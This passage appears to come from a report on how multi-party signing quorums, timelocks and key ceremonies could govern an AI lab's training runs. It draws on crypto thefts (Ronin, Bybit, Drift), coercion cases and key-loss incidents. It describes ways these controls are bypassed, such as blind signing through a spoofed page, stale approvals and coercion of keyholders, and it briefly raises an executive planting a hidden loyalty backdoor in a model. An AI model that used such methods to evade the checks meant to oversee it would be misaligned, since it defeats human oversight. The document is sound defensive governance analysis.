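Even then, Mozilla at first exempted the certificates DigiNotar had issued for Dutch government services. The government had asked browser makers to keep trusting them, arguing that they came from a separate process. Mozilla withdrew the exemption within days, when the government changed its mind after its own audit. Fox-IT's investigators had to leave two systems running throughout because the Dutch tax authority couldn't do without them.

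An AI lab has no equivalent of the browser. A government agency could refuse any model that lacked the keyholders' signatures, but an agency that depended on the model would be in the Dutch tax authority's position, with few substitutes for a leading lab. The agency would also never see a model kept for internal use. Withdrawing trust also happens only after a failure. It protected people from DigiNotar's later certificates, but it came too late for users whose email someone had already read.

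### What a lab could borrow

ICANN's ceremony is the best-documented case of a shared signing key that has worked for years. It copes well with accidents, but it is much weaker evidence that a shared key can withstand a determined executive. Everyone involved wanted to overcome the problems caused by the safe, the pandemic and the stray resolvers, and none of these accounts describes an ICANN executive pressing crypto officers to sign something they thought was wrong.

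The work is also more predictable and more public than a lab's. PTI publishes dates and agendas far ahead. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* already lists the generation of the next root key for 30 April 2027. The officers know what the HSM will sign before they travel, the result is public within weeks, and resolvers across the world check it. In the lab of the earlier example, keyholders would see perhaps 20 requests a day. Each would concern confidential data and require them to judge whether an exception was justified, and usually only the lab's own scheduler would check the signature. Putting those requests through a ceremony would either stop the lab's work or reduce the keyholders to inserting cards when told to.

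Ceremonies would suit a lab quite well, though, for the few decisions that are rare and foreseeable. The lab could hold them to generate its keys, to change the verifier's list of keyholders and, every quarter, to renew the training policy. The directors and the auditor would attend in person, the auditor would keep the recording, and the new policy would be signed several weeks before the old one expired. The recording would have to stay confidential, so the lab would lack the public audience that makes ICANN's ceremonies so hard to fake.

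A fixed calendar also makes unscheduled requests easier to spot and refuse. If the policy normally changes on four known dates a year, a request on a Thursday evening to drop the logging rule before the weekend stands out whatever the stated reason, and a keyholder who wants to refuse can say the change should wait until the next date.

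## Why have cryptocurrency quorums failed?

Cryptocurrency keyholders have to deal with thieves, while the people who unlock the internet's root key have mostly had to deal with broken locks and cancelled flights. Anyone who produces a valid signature can move the coins, usually irreversibly, and one shared account may hold hundreds of millions of dollars. Skilled attackers, including hackers who work for North Korea, therefore target these accounts constantly. The ledgers are public, so a big loss is hard to hide, and the company that lost the money usually has to explain how it happened.

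The public record underrepresents failed attacks, because a custodian has little reason to announce that a thief stole only two of the three keys he needed. The best-known cases therefore show how quorums fail but are poor evidence of how often they do. Most involve outsiders, although in two the company's own chief executive held power that should have been divided among the keyholders.

### Independent on paper

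Ronin is a blockchain built for the video game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a bridge, a service that locks coins on one blockchain and issues matching ones on another. In early 2022 the bridge had nine validators, servers that each had a signing key, and any five could approve a withdrawal. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine, so it needed one outside signature to approve a withdrawal.

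Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains where the fifth came from. In November 2021 the network had more users than it could handle, so Sky Mavis asked for help from the Axie DAO, a game-linked organisation that ran another validator. The DAO let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody removed Sky Mavis from the DAO's list of permitted signers.

The following March, hackers tricked a Sky Mavis employee and reached the company's four validators through its network. They then used a Sky Mavis server to get the DAO's signature, which the old permission still allowed. In two transactions they took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC (a digital dollar), worth more than $600 million at the time. The FBI blamed the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team.

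The small number of validators, which Ronin called the root cause, was only part of the problem, since extra validators run by Sky Mavis would have been compromised along with the first four. The company's first fix addressed the problem more directly by raising the threshold from five signatures to eight, so an intruder who controlled Sky Mavis's four validators would need four more from outside instead of one. However, any two servers could then stop all payments by going offline. Sky Mavis had originally chosen five because some servers kept falling behind, and a lab whose directors answer slowly would also be tempted to set a lower threshold.

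Multichain, another bridge, went further and split a single key into shares held on several servers. It used multi-party computation (MPC), the industry's usual name for the joint calculation behind threshold signatures. The Fantom Foundation, a customer, later sued, arguing that the user terms had promised servers "incapable of one-person control", according to the High Court of Singapore's *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024).

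On 21 May 2023 Chinese police took Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun, from his home. According to a company statement republished by Binance, staff then contacted the people who operated the MPC servers and learned that their access no longer worked. All the servers turned out to run in Zhaojun's personal cloud account. The police had his computers, phones and hardware wallets, and nobody on the team could log in.

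His family got into the account on 4 June, using information saved on his home computer. On 7 July someone moved users' assets to unknown addresses, and his sister said she found a login from the city of Kunming. Two days later she transferred most of what remained to addresses she controlled, and told the team she did so to protect it. The police detained her on 13 July, and Multichain closed. The Singapore judgment puts the July outflow at over $127 million, while the Fantom Foundation puts the total across all blockchains at more than $210 million.

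Nobody has publicly established who took the money. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, left open both an outside theft and an inside job, according to International Business Times' *MultiChain Abnormal Transfers Have The Markings Of A Rug Pull, Chainalysis Suggests*. The Singapore judge also made no finding on who took it. Multichain took no part in the case, so the judgment relies mostly on Fantom's account of the facts. But Multichain itself admitted in a statement that one person's account ran all the servers.

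The cryptography may have worked as designed. Whoever controlled the cloud account controlled every machine that held a share, so one login was enough to sign. Multichain is the closest of these cases to the lab's problem, because its documentation described a divided key while the chief executive controlled all the shares. An auditor checking a lab's quorum would learn more by asking who pays for each keyholder's server, who can reset its password and who can restore it from backup than by reading a list of five names.

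Ordinary custody practice isn't designed to stop an executive who has authority over all the approvers. IPTF, an Ethereum task force that publishes designs for financial institutions, warns that colluding servers can take the key and advises spreading them across separate operational domains. Its worked example is a bank that requires two of three approvals from its compliance, operations and treasury departments. That is a sensible defence against a dishonest trader, but all three departments presumably report to the same chief executive.

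### Signing without seeing

In the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, thieves robbed the exchange Bybit without stealing any keys. Bybit kept much of its ether in a cold wallet, an account whose keys stay offline except when someone signs. The wallet was a Safe multisignature account that required three signatures. On 21 February 2025, three signers approved what looked like a routine internal transfer, and the exchange lost 401,347 ether and other assets, together worth more than $1.4 billion.

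The attackers, whom investigators again identified as the Lazarus Group, had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe. Through it they added a few lines of code to the website on which customers prepare and approve transactions. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, a study for the security company NCC Group, reconstructed how it worked:

1. The code checked whose account was open, and the site behaved normally for everyone except Bybit.
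2. When a Bybit signer went to approve a transfer, the code saved a copy of the genuine request and put a different one in its place.
3. The signer's wallet signed the substitute.
4. The code restored the genuine details and sent them on with the false request's signature, so the next signer also saw an ordinary transfer.

The substitute transaction was disguised as a transfer of zero tokens, but it overwrote the account's stored address for the program that checks signatures and releases funds. The new address pointed to a program the attackers had written, which let them empty the account. The equivalent at a lab would be three keyholders approving what they thought was a routine job, but which replaced the program that verifies their signatures.

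The signers could have noticed the switch only on their wallets, which had received the substituted transaction. But wallets show such a request as long strings of characters, and some models can't show its contents at all, so the holder has to sign without being able to read it. The clearest warning was a field set to 1 instead of 0, which lets outside code run with the account's own powers. A signer who spotted it might still have approved the transaction, because Bybit had signed a legitimate one of the same type on 14 January.

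A higher threshold wouldn't have helped much. Every signer was looking at the same website, so a fourth and fifth signer would probably have approved the substitute too.

Bybit (2025) stressed that its own systems were intact and that the attackers had deceived its signers. The security firm Sygnia also found no break-in at Bybit, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. Rivas and colleagues criticize the signers for trusting the website and not checking carefully what they signed. They add that the account could do far more than Bybit needed. An account that could only send coins couldn't have replaced its own program, even with three people's signatures.

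The second criticism matters most for a lab. A request to run a job should not be able to change the training policy or the verifier, whatever it contains. Those changes should require a separate type of request that looks obviously different, and preferably separate keys.

A lab's keyholders would probably review requests on an internal web page that the lab's engineers maintain. A chief executive with one engineer's help could make the page show "logging: required" while the keyholders' devices signed a manifest with logging off. The keyholders would catch this only if they read the manifest on their own devices. Reading it would be easier at a lab than it was at Bybit, because the lab designs its own manifest and can write the important lines in plain English.

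Rivas and colleagues also suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against preset rules. At a lab, the outside auditor could run the service on software from a different supplier. It would compare what the keyholders signed with what the web page had shown them, and the scheduler would wait for the result.

### Permissions nobody withdrew

The forgotten permission at Ronin went unused for about three months before it led to financial losses, while the dangerous approvals at Drift, a derivatives exchange on the Solana blockchain, were at most a few days old.

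The cryptocurrency exchange Drift gave control over its most important settings to a five-member Security Council. According to the security firm QuillAudits, Drift moved the council on 27 March 2026 to a new arrangement that required two of five signatures and had no timelock. A timelock is a compulsory wait between approving a change and putting it into effect. Users had more than $550 million on the exchange.

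An unused approval on Solana normally expires in a minute or two. A feature called a durable nonce removes that limit, which helps when signers work offline or in different time zones. Between 23 and 30 March, the attacker set up durable nonces linked to council members and got some of them to sign transactions whose real purpose they didn't understand. The signatures were genuine, and the durable nonces kept them from expiring. Four Pillars, a research firm, found no leaked keys and no software flaw.

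The change of council on 27 March seems to have set the attacker back slightly. Blockaid, another security firm, writes that the attacker already had enough signatures under the old council and obtained one from a member of the new council on 30 March, bringing the total back to two. On 1 April the attacker submitted two of the stored transactions within about two seconds and became Drift's administrator. Garcia (2026) reported a loss of $280 million, and BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) estimates $285.3 million. The law firm Crowell & Moring attributes the theft to North Koreans who exploited staff's trust (*Drift Protocol Exploit*, 2026).

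QuillAudits and Blockaid both sell products that they say could have caught the attack, so their accounts of what happened are more reliable than the fixes they recommend. The clearer lesson is that a timelock of even two days would have let the three members who hadn't signed ask why someone was about to replace the administrator.

A lab could accumulate stale approvals even without an attacker. Suppose two keyholders sign an exception in March so that a customer's data can skip review, and the customer then cancels. If their signatures never expire, the chief executive can keep them and seek a third in November, perhaps from a new director who assumes the first two had a good reason. Each signature should therefore expire after a few days, and any change to the list of keyholders should cancel all pending approvals. Standing permissions also need an end date, which Ronin's lacked, and the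 verifier should enforce it automatically.

A timelock would suit the lab's three-of-five rule. A change that weakened a control would take effect only 72 hours after the third signature, and any keyholder could call for a new vote in that time. The weekend job approved on Thursday evening then couldn't start before Sunday evening. Customers with a real emergency would sometimes have to wait too.

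### FTX had almost nothing to bypass

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. John Ray, who took over as chief executive to manage the bankruptcy and had earlier worked on Enron's, told a committee of Congress that he had never seen such a failure of corporate controls. He blamed the "absolute concentration of control" in a very small group. *Testimony of Mr. John J. Ray III* (Ray, 2022) states that senior managers could access the systems that stored customers' assets, and that nothing prevented them from redirecting those assets. FTX also stored some of the keys to hundreds of millions of dollars without effective security or encryption. An earlier court filing, *There was no digital security at FTX* (Ray, 2022), describes a shared email account used to access the company's private keys.

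His team's longer report, published the following April, found that FTX kept nearly all its cryptocurrency in hot wallets, whose keys sit on machines connected to the internet, according to The Block. Many employees could access certain keys and move the corresponding assets on their own, TechTarget reported. CoinGeek, a trade site with partisan views, adds that FTX generally didn't use multisignatures or MPC, and that where it did, it stored all three necessary keys in one place.

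A quorum would have stopped an employee from emptying a wallet, but it might not have stopped Bankman-Fried. Ray testified that Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda, could borrow customers' money from the exchange without any effective limit. The company's own systems allowed those loans, so keyholders asked to sign the resulting payments could have seen nothing wrong with them. To protect customers, the keyholders would have needed control over the lending rules as well as the wallets. A lab's chief executive could similarly persuade keyholders to approve a standing exemption for one small research team, then send that team every job the controls would otherwise block.

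People inside FTX did object. According to Fortune (2023), Ray's team alleged that one employee's bonus was cut drastically after he raised concerns, and that he refused when a senior company lawyer told him to apologise to Bankman-Fried. The team also alleged that a lawyer at the trading arm lost their job after complaining about the lack of controls. If these people had held signing keys, they could have blocked payments by refusing to sign. That power would also have given others more reason to threaten them, which raises the question of whether keyholders can withstand pressure.

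### What custodians changed

Sky Mavis replaced its validators within days of finding the theft. Ronin's *Back to Building* sets a target of 21 validators within three months and more than 100 eventually, and promises that very large withdrawals will need a person's approval. Both changes go beyond cryptography by bringing more organisations into the quorum and adding human review.

The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported that the team behind Safe's website rebuilt its systems, changed all its passwords and keys, and promised to lead an industry effort to make transactions easier to verify. Rivas and colleagues found that Safe's servers now reject a request whose signature doesn't match its contents, which would have caught the Bybit substitution when the first signature came in. An attacker who controls both the website and the servers could still bypass this check.

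*The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025), Bybit's own press release, lists nine audits, more than 50 new measures, a switch to MPC, wider use of HSMs and a rule that security experts must supervise every signing throughout. The supervision addresses what went wrong in February if the experts read the transaction on their own equipment.

Switching to MPC doesn't by itself prevent blind signing, because dividing a key doesn't change what its holders see. Someone fooled by a false screen will contribute a share as readily as a signature. In Blockworks' *Solana multisig provider conducting ‘comprehensive review’ after Safe exploit*, a company called Cube says that it chose MPC over multisignatures partly because MPC prevents blind signing. But that protection comes from the policy engine that companies usually install alongside MPC, a program that checks each request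 against limits and approved destinations. IPTF warns that a compromised policy engine can release signatures that break the rules, and recommends adding offline approvals for large sums.

These repairs all protect a company from outsiders, but they would do little to stop its chief executive, who can usually replace the supervisors and edit the policy engine's list.

### Evidence that quorums helped

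The failures themselves provide the best evidence that a quorum can stop a thief. The Ronin attackers had access throughout Sky Mavis's network and held all four of its signing keys, but they couldn't take anything until they found the DAO's old permission. If someone had removed that permission in December, the five-of-nine rule would probably have stopped them, at least for a while. They might then have attacked the DAO directly, but they would have had to break into a second organisation.

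Companies without a quorum are easier to rob. Ten days before the Drift theft, a project called Resolv was breached, and Four Pillars blames the lack of any multisignature. At FTX, an intruder would have needed to compromise only one of many employees. These comparisons suggest that even a quorum that eventually fails makes an attack harder, but they don't show how much harder.

### Missing coins and altered models

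Ronin's loss was visible on the public ledger, but nobody at Sky Mavis checked it for six days. The company had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, and it learned of the theft on 29 March, when a customer complained about being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. Staff could then see how much was missing and confirm which five validators had signed.

Stolen cryptocurrency shows up as a missing balance, but a lab that ran the weekend job would have no similar loss to discover. The original checkpoint would still be in storage, and the new one might answer ordinary questions equally well. If the chief executive had planted a hidden loyalty in the new checkpoint, it might stay dormant until the right instruction arrived, and no customer would complain before then.

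Coins usually leave a custodian's control as soon as the ledger accepts the transfer, but a newly trained model stays on the lab's machines until someone copies or deploys it, so discovering the model a few days late may not be disastrous. Sky Mavis raised $150 million to help repay its users, and Bybit absorbed its loss, but once a copy of a model is out, a lab can't recover it by paying.

The keyholders therefore need a check that serves the same purpose as the balance. Each week, the outside auditor could compare the list of checkpoints in storage or in use with the manifests that the keyholders or their automated signers had approved. A checkpoint without a manifest would be the equivalent of missing coins. The auditor would have to get the list directly from the storage system, not from the executive's staff.

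## Can keyholders hold out against coercion?

People at FTX who only objected reportedly lost a bonus or a job, and a lab's keyholders could expect harder pressure because they can block a decision. Cryptography doesn't help with this, because a verifier only counts valid signatures, and a director's signature is just as valid if she signs because someone has taken her son hostage.

Pressure on a keyholder could come from four sources. Criminals or a hostile state could use violence. A court or government agency could order her to sign. Her employer could suspend her or cut her pay, or threaten to. A chief executive she likes could ask for her trust, saying there is no time to explain. In the weekend case, the chief executive would probably begin with trust and urgency, then threaten jobs and pay if that failed.

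### Violence

On 21 January 2025, kidnappers took David Balland and his wife from their home in central France. Balland had co-founded Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, but hadn't worked there since 2021. The kidnappers sent another co-founder, Eric Larchevêque, a ransom demand and a video of Balland's mutilated finger, according to Free Malaysia Today's *French police arrest 10 over crypto executive’s kidnapping* (2025). Police freed Balland the next day and found his wife, tied up in a car, the day after that. Someone had paid part of the ransom, but investigators traced and froze nearly all of that payment, according to Strauss's Reuters report, *Kidnapped co-founder of French crypto firm Ledger had his hand mutilated*.

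Cryptocurrency holders call the use of violence or threats to steal their holdings a wrench attack, after a cartoon in which a thief threatens the owner with a $5 wrench instead of trying to break the code. *Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks* (2026), from the security company CertiK, counts 52 verified cases worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 39 a year earlier. France had 33 of them. Home invasions rose from one to 20. CertiK's *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* counts 72 cases in 2025. The Block's *A record year for wrench attacks* (2026) cites about 70 from a separate log kept by the security specialist Jameson Lopp.

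These figures cover only attacks that became public and could be verified. The French interior minister counted 77 in the first half of 2026, more than twice CertiK's figure for France. CertiK's $124 million for those six months includes unpaid ransom demands and funds that the authorities froze, so it isn't a total of stolen money.

*Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024) identified 105 attacks in news reports from December 2014 to October 2023. The attackers got what they wanted in 70 and failed in 29, and the reports don't give the outcome of the other six. The researchers also interviewed ten victims and experts, who described 11 attacks. The victims had reported only two of those to the police. Neither dataset compares people who could move their money alone with people who needed a co-signer, so neither measures how much a quorum helps.

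Splitting the key should help somewhat, since a gang that needs three signatures has to reach three people. But Balland's kidnappers pressured a colleague who was safe at the time. If a gang held one of the lab's five keyholders and sent a video of the captive to the other four, two of them might well sign. Most people would, and refusing is a lot to ask of them. CertiK also reports that attackers increasingly threaten a keyholder's spouse, parent or child instead of the keyholder.

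A chief executive is unlikely to use violence against keyholders to get a training job approved. Violence is more likely from a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service that wants the weights or a backdoor, and publishing the keyholders' names and home towns would make such an attack easier.

### Court orders

Ladar Levison owned and ran Lavabit, an encrypted email service with more than 400,000 users. On 28 June 2013 the FBI obtained an order to collect data about one customer's messages as they passed through his servers. *In re Under Seal*, the appeal court's opinion by Agee (2014), describes what followed. Levison put off the FBI's agents and ignored their requests to talk for 11 days. In mid-July he let them install their device, but it was useless without the keys that encrypted the traffic. A judge ordered him to hand over the keys by 2 August. He delivered them as an 11-page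 printout in 4-point type, most of it illegible. The judge then fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy, and he gave in after two days.

The FBI was after a single Lavabit customer, but any one of the service's five key pairs could have exposed all its users. Levison closed the service and wrote that he was not allowed to explain why, in a statement republished by the digital-rights group EFF. According to Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit*, the appeal court upheld the penalties without deciding whether the government may demand such keys, because Levison hadn't raised his objections in time.

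Splitting Lavabit's keys among five Americans would have led to five court orders instead of one. The five would probably have taken longer to comply than Levison, who took six weeks, but each would have faced the same daily fine, and few directors would accept that for a company they don't own.

A court can also order a key's owner to use it without making them hand it over. In February 2016 the FBI had an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. A federal magistrate ordered Apple to remove that protection and the limit on guesses, and the order allowed for custom software, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases. The FBI couldn't write the software itself because an iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed. In its application,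 the U.S. Department of Justice said Apple had the "exclusive technical means" to help.

Apple (2016) asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that a judge could not conscript a company in this way. In a footnote to *Government’s Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (U.S. Attorney for the Central District of California, 2016), the prosecutors said they had not demanded Apple's source code and signing key, which they thought Apple would like even less, but could do so as an alternative. The FBI then got into the phone without Apple's help, and the magistrate withdrew the order on 29 March. No higher court ruled on it.

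The magistrate directed the order at the company. A court that wanted a lab to train or alter a model could likewise order the lab to change its verifier, without involving any keyholder. Some such orders would be proper. Keyholders exist to restrain the lab's leaders, and a design that also blocked every lawful court order would be hard to defend and probably wouldn't survive its first legal challenge.

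### Leave, pay and trust

An employer can act faster than a court. In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Trump administration had put the two top security officials at USAID, the American foreign-aid agency, on leave after they refused to let staff from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) see classified material in restricted areas. The officials had refused because the DOGE staff lacked the necessary clearance. According to the AP's sources, the staff got in anyway. A DOGE spokeswoman said that nobody had seen classified material without proper clearance.

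The two officials could keep people out only while they held their jobs. A suspended keyholder is in a stronger position because her missing signature still counts as a refusal. If the chief executive put the head of safety on leave, the chief executive would still need two signatures from the two directors and the auditor, with one fewer person to ask. The suspension wouldn't help her until she could appoint a replacement keyholder.

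A suspended keyholder can keep withholding her signature only if she takes the key with her. If it is in a hardware security module in her office, or on a laptop that the company can unlock remotely, the company has the key and needs at most a PIN. She might also sign before she is suspended. A head of safety with a mortgage and unvested shares may decide, perhaps correctly, that blocking one weekend training job isn't worth risking them.

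Pressure that relies on trust leaves even less evidence. Suppose the chief executive calls a director who has known her for ten years and says that the customer will walk away by Friday noon and that 40 people's jobs depend on the contract. She threatens nobody, and everything she says may be true. The director signs because refusing would feel like an accusation. No dataset counts such calls, though they are probably the most common way for a quorum to fail. The call leaves the director no time to think and nobody to consult, as do the attackers in a more brutal version of the method that CertiK describes.

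### Forcing a refusal

An attacker might instead coerce keyholders into withholding their signatures. Under the three-of-five rule, an attacker would need to coerce three people either to force a change through or to block one. Raising the threshold to four would make it harder to force a change through, which would take four people, but easier to block one, which would take only two.

A chief executive might want to block the removal of a key that her administrator had copied, or prevent the keyholders from renewing the training policy before it expired. If jobs could run freely under an expired policy, blocking the renewal would remove every control. The verifier should therefore apply its strictest rules when a policy expires.

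The power to stop a run is the hardest to suppress, because any one keyholder can use it and the chief executive would have to silence all four others. A gang that frightened one keyholder could also halt the lab's main run, but only for the three days that a single order lasts.

Detaining a keyholder has the same effect as forcing her to refuse to sign. When Chinese police detained Multichain's chief executive, his colleagues lost access to the servers.

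### Distress signals and delays

A lab could give each keyholder a secret second PIN to use when forced to sign. This PIN would sign with a different key, and the verifier would show the signature as accepted while alerting the other keyholders. CertiK recommends a simpler measure, emergency code words for families. Ordekian and colleagues suggest wallets that can produce a false proof that they are empty. Neither recommendation comes with test results.

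A keyholder's duress alarm has to stay hidden from the person coercing them. The verifier's list of public keys shows which ones are for emergencies, and the chief executive's administrators could read it, so an outside custodian would have to keep the list and receive the alerts. The coerced request would also have to appear to succeed, because a kidnapper who saw it fail might hurt the hostage. That works only if every approved change has a mandatory waiting period, during which the other keyholders can quietly cancel it. People mix up PINs they use once a year, so the lab would need drills and would still get false alarms.

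Distress signals might be most useful when the pressure comes from the signer's employer. The head of safety could sign as she was told, keep her job and tell the auditor that she had signed under pressure. The chief executive would learn that the auditor had cancelled the request, but not which signer had raised the alarm, as long as the auditor also cancelled some requests for other reasons.

The evidence for delays is better, but still limited. In two of the cases that Ordekian and colleagues collected, attackers forced their victims to start a transfer, but the exchange held it for 24 hours and the victims used that time to stop it.

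The 72-hour wait suggested earlier for any change that weakens a control would have been long enough for Balland. A signature forced from him on Tuesday morning would have taken effect on Friday morning, after the police had freed him and his wife. The wait would have been too short in a case CertiK describes from Malaysia in April 2026, when kidnappers held a South Korean man for four days until his family paid about $3 million. Kidnappers who know the rule can also plan to hold their hostage for longer. A wait protects people only if somebody checks on them during it, so another keyholder should have to speak to each signer before the change takes effect, and cancel it if any signer can't be reached.

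Delays are most effective against appeals to urgency. If everyone at the lab knows that no exception can start in less than 72 hours, there is no point in calling the director on Thursday about a Friday deadline, and she can decline without seeming to distrust a friend. She also has three days to ask the auditor what he thinks.

A waiting period offers almost no protection against a court order, which will still be in force when the period ends, but it gives the keyholders time to find a lawyer. Levison's objections failed partly because he raised them too late, and he had represented himself at his first hearing.

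### Keyholders in several countries

After his experience, Levison advised people not to trust their private data to any company with physical ties to the United States. A lab could apply the same idea to its keyholders. Under a three-of-five rule, if no more than two keyholders lived in any one country, no single country's courts could force a change through or block one. The five would have to live in at least three countries.

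The Apple case shows the main weakness of this plan. The verifier and the engineers who maintain it are in one country, and its courts can order the company to alter the verifier without the foreign keyholders' consent. Spreading the keys gives real protection only if the verifier is also beyond those courts' reach, for example because a custodian abroad runs the service that releases the decryption keys. The lab's government might not allow that for a model it considers important to national security.

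Foreign keyholders bring their own risks. In five of the cases that Ordekian and colleagues found, corrupt police in India, Ukraine and Nigeria took people to police stations and used fake reports to extort cryptocurrency from them. A keyholder's home government may also want something from an American lab and pressure the keyholder to get it. Keyholders also travel, so a director who lives in Zurich can receive a court order at an airport in New York.

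None of this protects keyholders from their employer, since a chief executive can end their contracts just as easily wherever they work.

### Telling outsiders

Levison couldn't tell his users what the government had asked of him. A lab could have its verifier publish a short notice automatically whenever a quorum approved weakening a control. The notice would give the date, the type of change and a hash of the manifest, and the verifier wouldn't apply the change until the notice had appeared. The hash wouldn't reveal anything about the customer or the data, but it would prevent the lab from later substituting a different manifest.

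A public notice lets people who aren't being coerced see that something has happened. Keyholders who hadn't signed would learn of it at once, and an unexpected request would alert a kidnapped director's colleagues. A chief executive who persuaded two keyholders to make a quiet exception would also have to explain it to journalists and customers.

A court could order the lab to stop publishing its notices, as a gag order silenced Levison, but regular readers might suspect a court order when the notices stopped. To prevent that, the court would have to order the lab to publish false notices, a more extreme demand that lawyers would have a better chance of resisting.

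If the lab published a notice for each of 20 daily exceptions, outsiders would stop reading the notices within a month. The lab should publish only changes to the policy, the verifier and the list of keyholders, plus a weekly count of exceptions. The count would show the public if exceptions had doubled since a new director arrived.

### Making compliance impossible

Keyholders can resist coercion better if they are unable to comply than if they have to refuse. Apple's published security guide describes hardware security modules (HSMs) that help people recover their saved passwords after losing their devices. The HSM's firmware, its built-in software, allows ten wrong guesses at a customer's code and then destroys the record. Changing the firmware takes administrator cards, which Apple says it has destroyed. Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, told a conference in 2016 that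 the company had put the cards through a blender. Any attempt to change the firmware or reach the private key makes the HSMs delete the key.

A court could order Apple to help unlock the San Bernardino phone because Apple could still sign new software for it. Apple has no key to sign new software for these HSMs, so it could not comply with an order to allow an eleventh guess. Threatening or dismissing its staff would not change that.

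A lab could do the same with the key-release gate for a finished model, by setting its HSM to serve only machines with approved logging software and then destroying the cards. Nobody could then train that model without logs, however many keyholders agreed, unless they already had a decrypted copy. But logging software needs repairs, and if the approved version can never change, the first serious bug will make the model either unsafe or unusable. Letting somebody approve new versions would allow repairs, but that person would then face the pressure instead.

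At Lavabit, pressure shifted to the keys that one person still held. The company had encrypted customers' stored mail so that, in theory, only the customers could read it. The FBI's main fight with Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, was over his keys for mail in transit.

It therefore makes sense to freeze only rules that a lab would rarely have a good reason to change, perhaps the minimum number of signatures, the 72-hour wait and the automatic notice. The lab could still update its software and its policy, but even a unanimous quorum couldn't do so secretly or in less than 72 hours. Outsiders would also want proof that the cards had been destroyed. Apple's customers have to trust its word on this, but a lab could destroy its cards at a key ceremony in front of the auditor, who would first have to count how many the manufacturer had supplied.

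### An executive with time

A chief executive may have ten years to get the signatures she wants, whereas kidnappers have to hurry because the police are looking for them. She can wait for a stubborn keyholder's term to end, or remove him as far as company law allows, and choose a successor who agrees with her. The successor will sign without being threatened, so he will not send a distress signal, and a 72-hour wait will hardly matter to her.

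Slowing the replacement of keyholders would hinder the chief executive more. Suppose the lab could change only one keyholder every 90 days, and a new keyholder's signature didn't count for the first 90. If she needed two signatures besides her own, she would have to wait 180 days for two friendly appointments to take effect, or 90 if the head of safety already signed whatever she asked. Until the new keyholder's signature counts, the departing one should keep the right to halt a run, though not to approve one. The public notice should name him and include his reasons in his own words if he wants to give them.

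The 90-day delay has to apply to the verifier's list of keys, even if the company's records already show someone new in the post. A chief executive can appoint a new head of safety in an afternoon, but the servers would still require the old one's signature until the delay ended. That gives the remaining keyholders, the press and perhaps a regulator three months to ask why she wanted the change.

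An irrevocable rule stays in force however long an executive waits, but it covers only the models that the lab locked before destroying the cards. She can still order a new model trained from scratch on new machines, under rules she prefers. That would take months and a great deal of money, and at a large lab hundreds of people would know about it, so it would be much harder to hide than a weekend fine-tuning job.

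## What happens when keys are lost or approvals get in the way?

A quorum can fail without an attack. Keyholders lose keys, devices break, and people who approve the same kind of request every day stop reading the requests. The organisation then wants a quick fix, and the quickest is usually to require fewer approvals.

### The cryptologists who lost a key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) is the main academic society for people who design the kind of schemes a lab would use. In autumn 2025, it held an online election for three directors and four officers. Voting closed on 16 November after a month, according to Daily Friend's *human fumble foxes crypto fiends* (2025), but the association couldn't announce a result.

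The voting software, Helios, encrypts every ballot. Three trustees each held part of the key material, and all three had to take part to decrypt the tally. The association's statement, copied to a mailing list under the title *When your security is too secure*, explains that this stopped any two trustees from colluding to fix the outcome or read individual votes. One trustee then permanently lost his private key, which the association called an honest mistake. Nobody could count the votes, even though the ballots were intact and the other two trustees could do their part.

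The IACR threw out the election and its members had to vote again over another month, heise online's *WTF* reported. The trustee resigned, and the IACR changed its rule so that any two of the three keys are enough, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025).

The new rule fixes the problem by giving up the protection that the old one was meant to provide, because two trustees can now collude. Suppose, for illustration, that each keyholder has a 5% chance of losing a key and a 5% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others:

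| Rule | Chance that lost keys block it | Chance that dishonest keyholders can misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 1 in 7 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Two of three | 1 in 140 | 1 in 140 |
| Three of five | 1 in 860 | 1 in 860 |

The change is reasonable for a learned society, because a lost election is a nuisance and a conspiracy to read the ballots is unlikely. But the IACR could also have kept its guarantee against any two colluding trustees by adding two more and requiring three of five. That would have meant finding two more volunteers, while lowering the threshold required none.

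### Three dead sticks in Basel

On 5 March 2026, three days before a national referendum, the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt warned the federal government that it might be unable to decrypt its electronic votes. The code to open the electronic ballot box was on USB sticks, all of which had failed, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026). The canton never counted the 2,048 votes. They would not have changed the results, but Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted* quotes a voter in France who said she learned of the problem too late to vote another way.

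The sticks' failure may not have been an accident. Prosecutors opened a criminal case after police specialists found grounds for an initial suspicion of electoral fraud. Stefan Rothenbühler, a security expert quoted in SRF's *E-voting-Panne*, strongly suspects a local mistake and says that people often forget a key's expiry date. Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026), by a researcher who has spent years looking for flaws in the voting system, argues that three such sticks wouldn't fail together by chance. He thinks someone with physical access probably entered wrong PINs until the sticks erased themselves. This is an informed guess, because he worked from public statements and the system's published design and didn't have the sticks to examine. Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) reported that the canton's e-voting trial was still suspended on 30 November.

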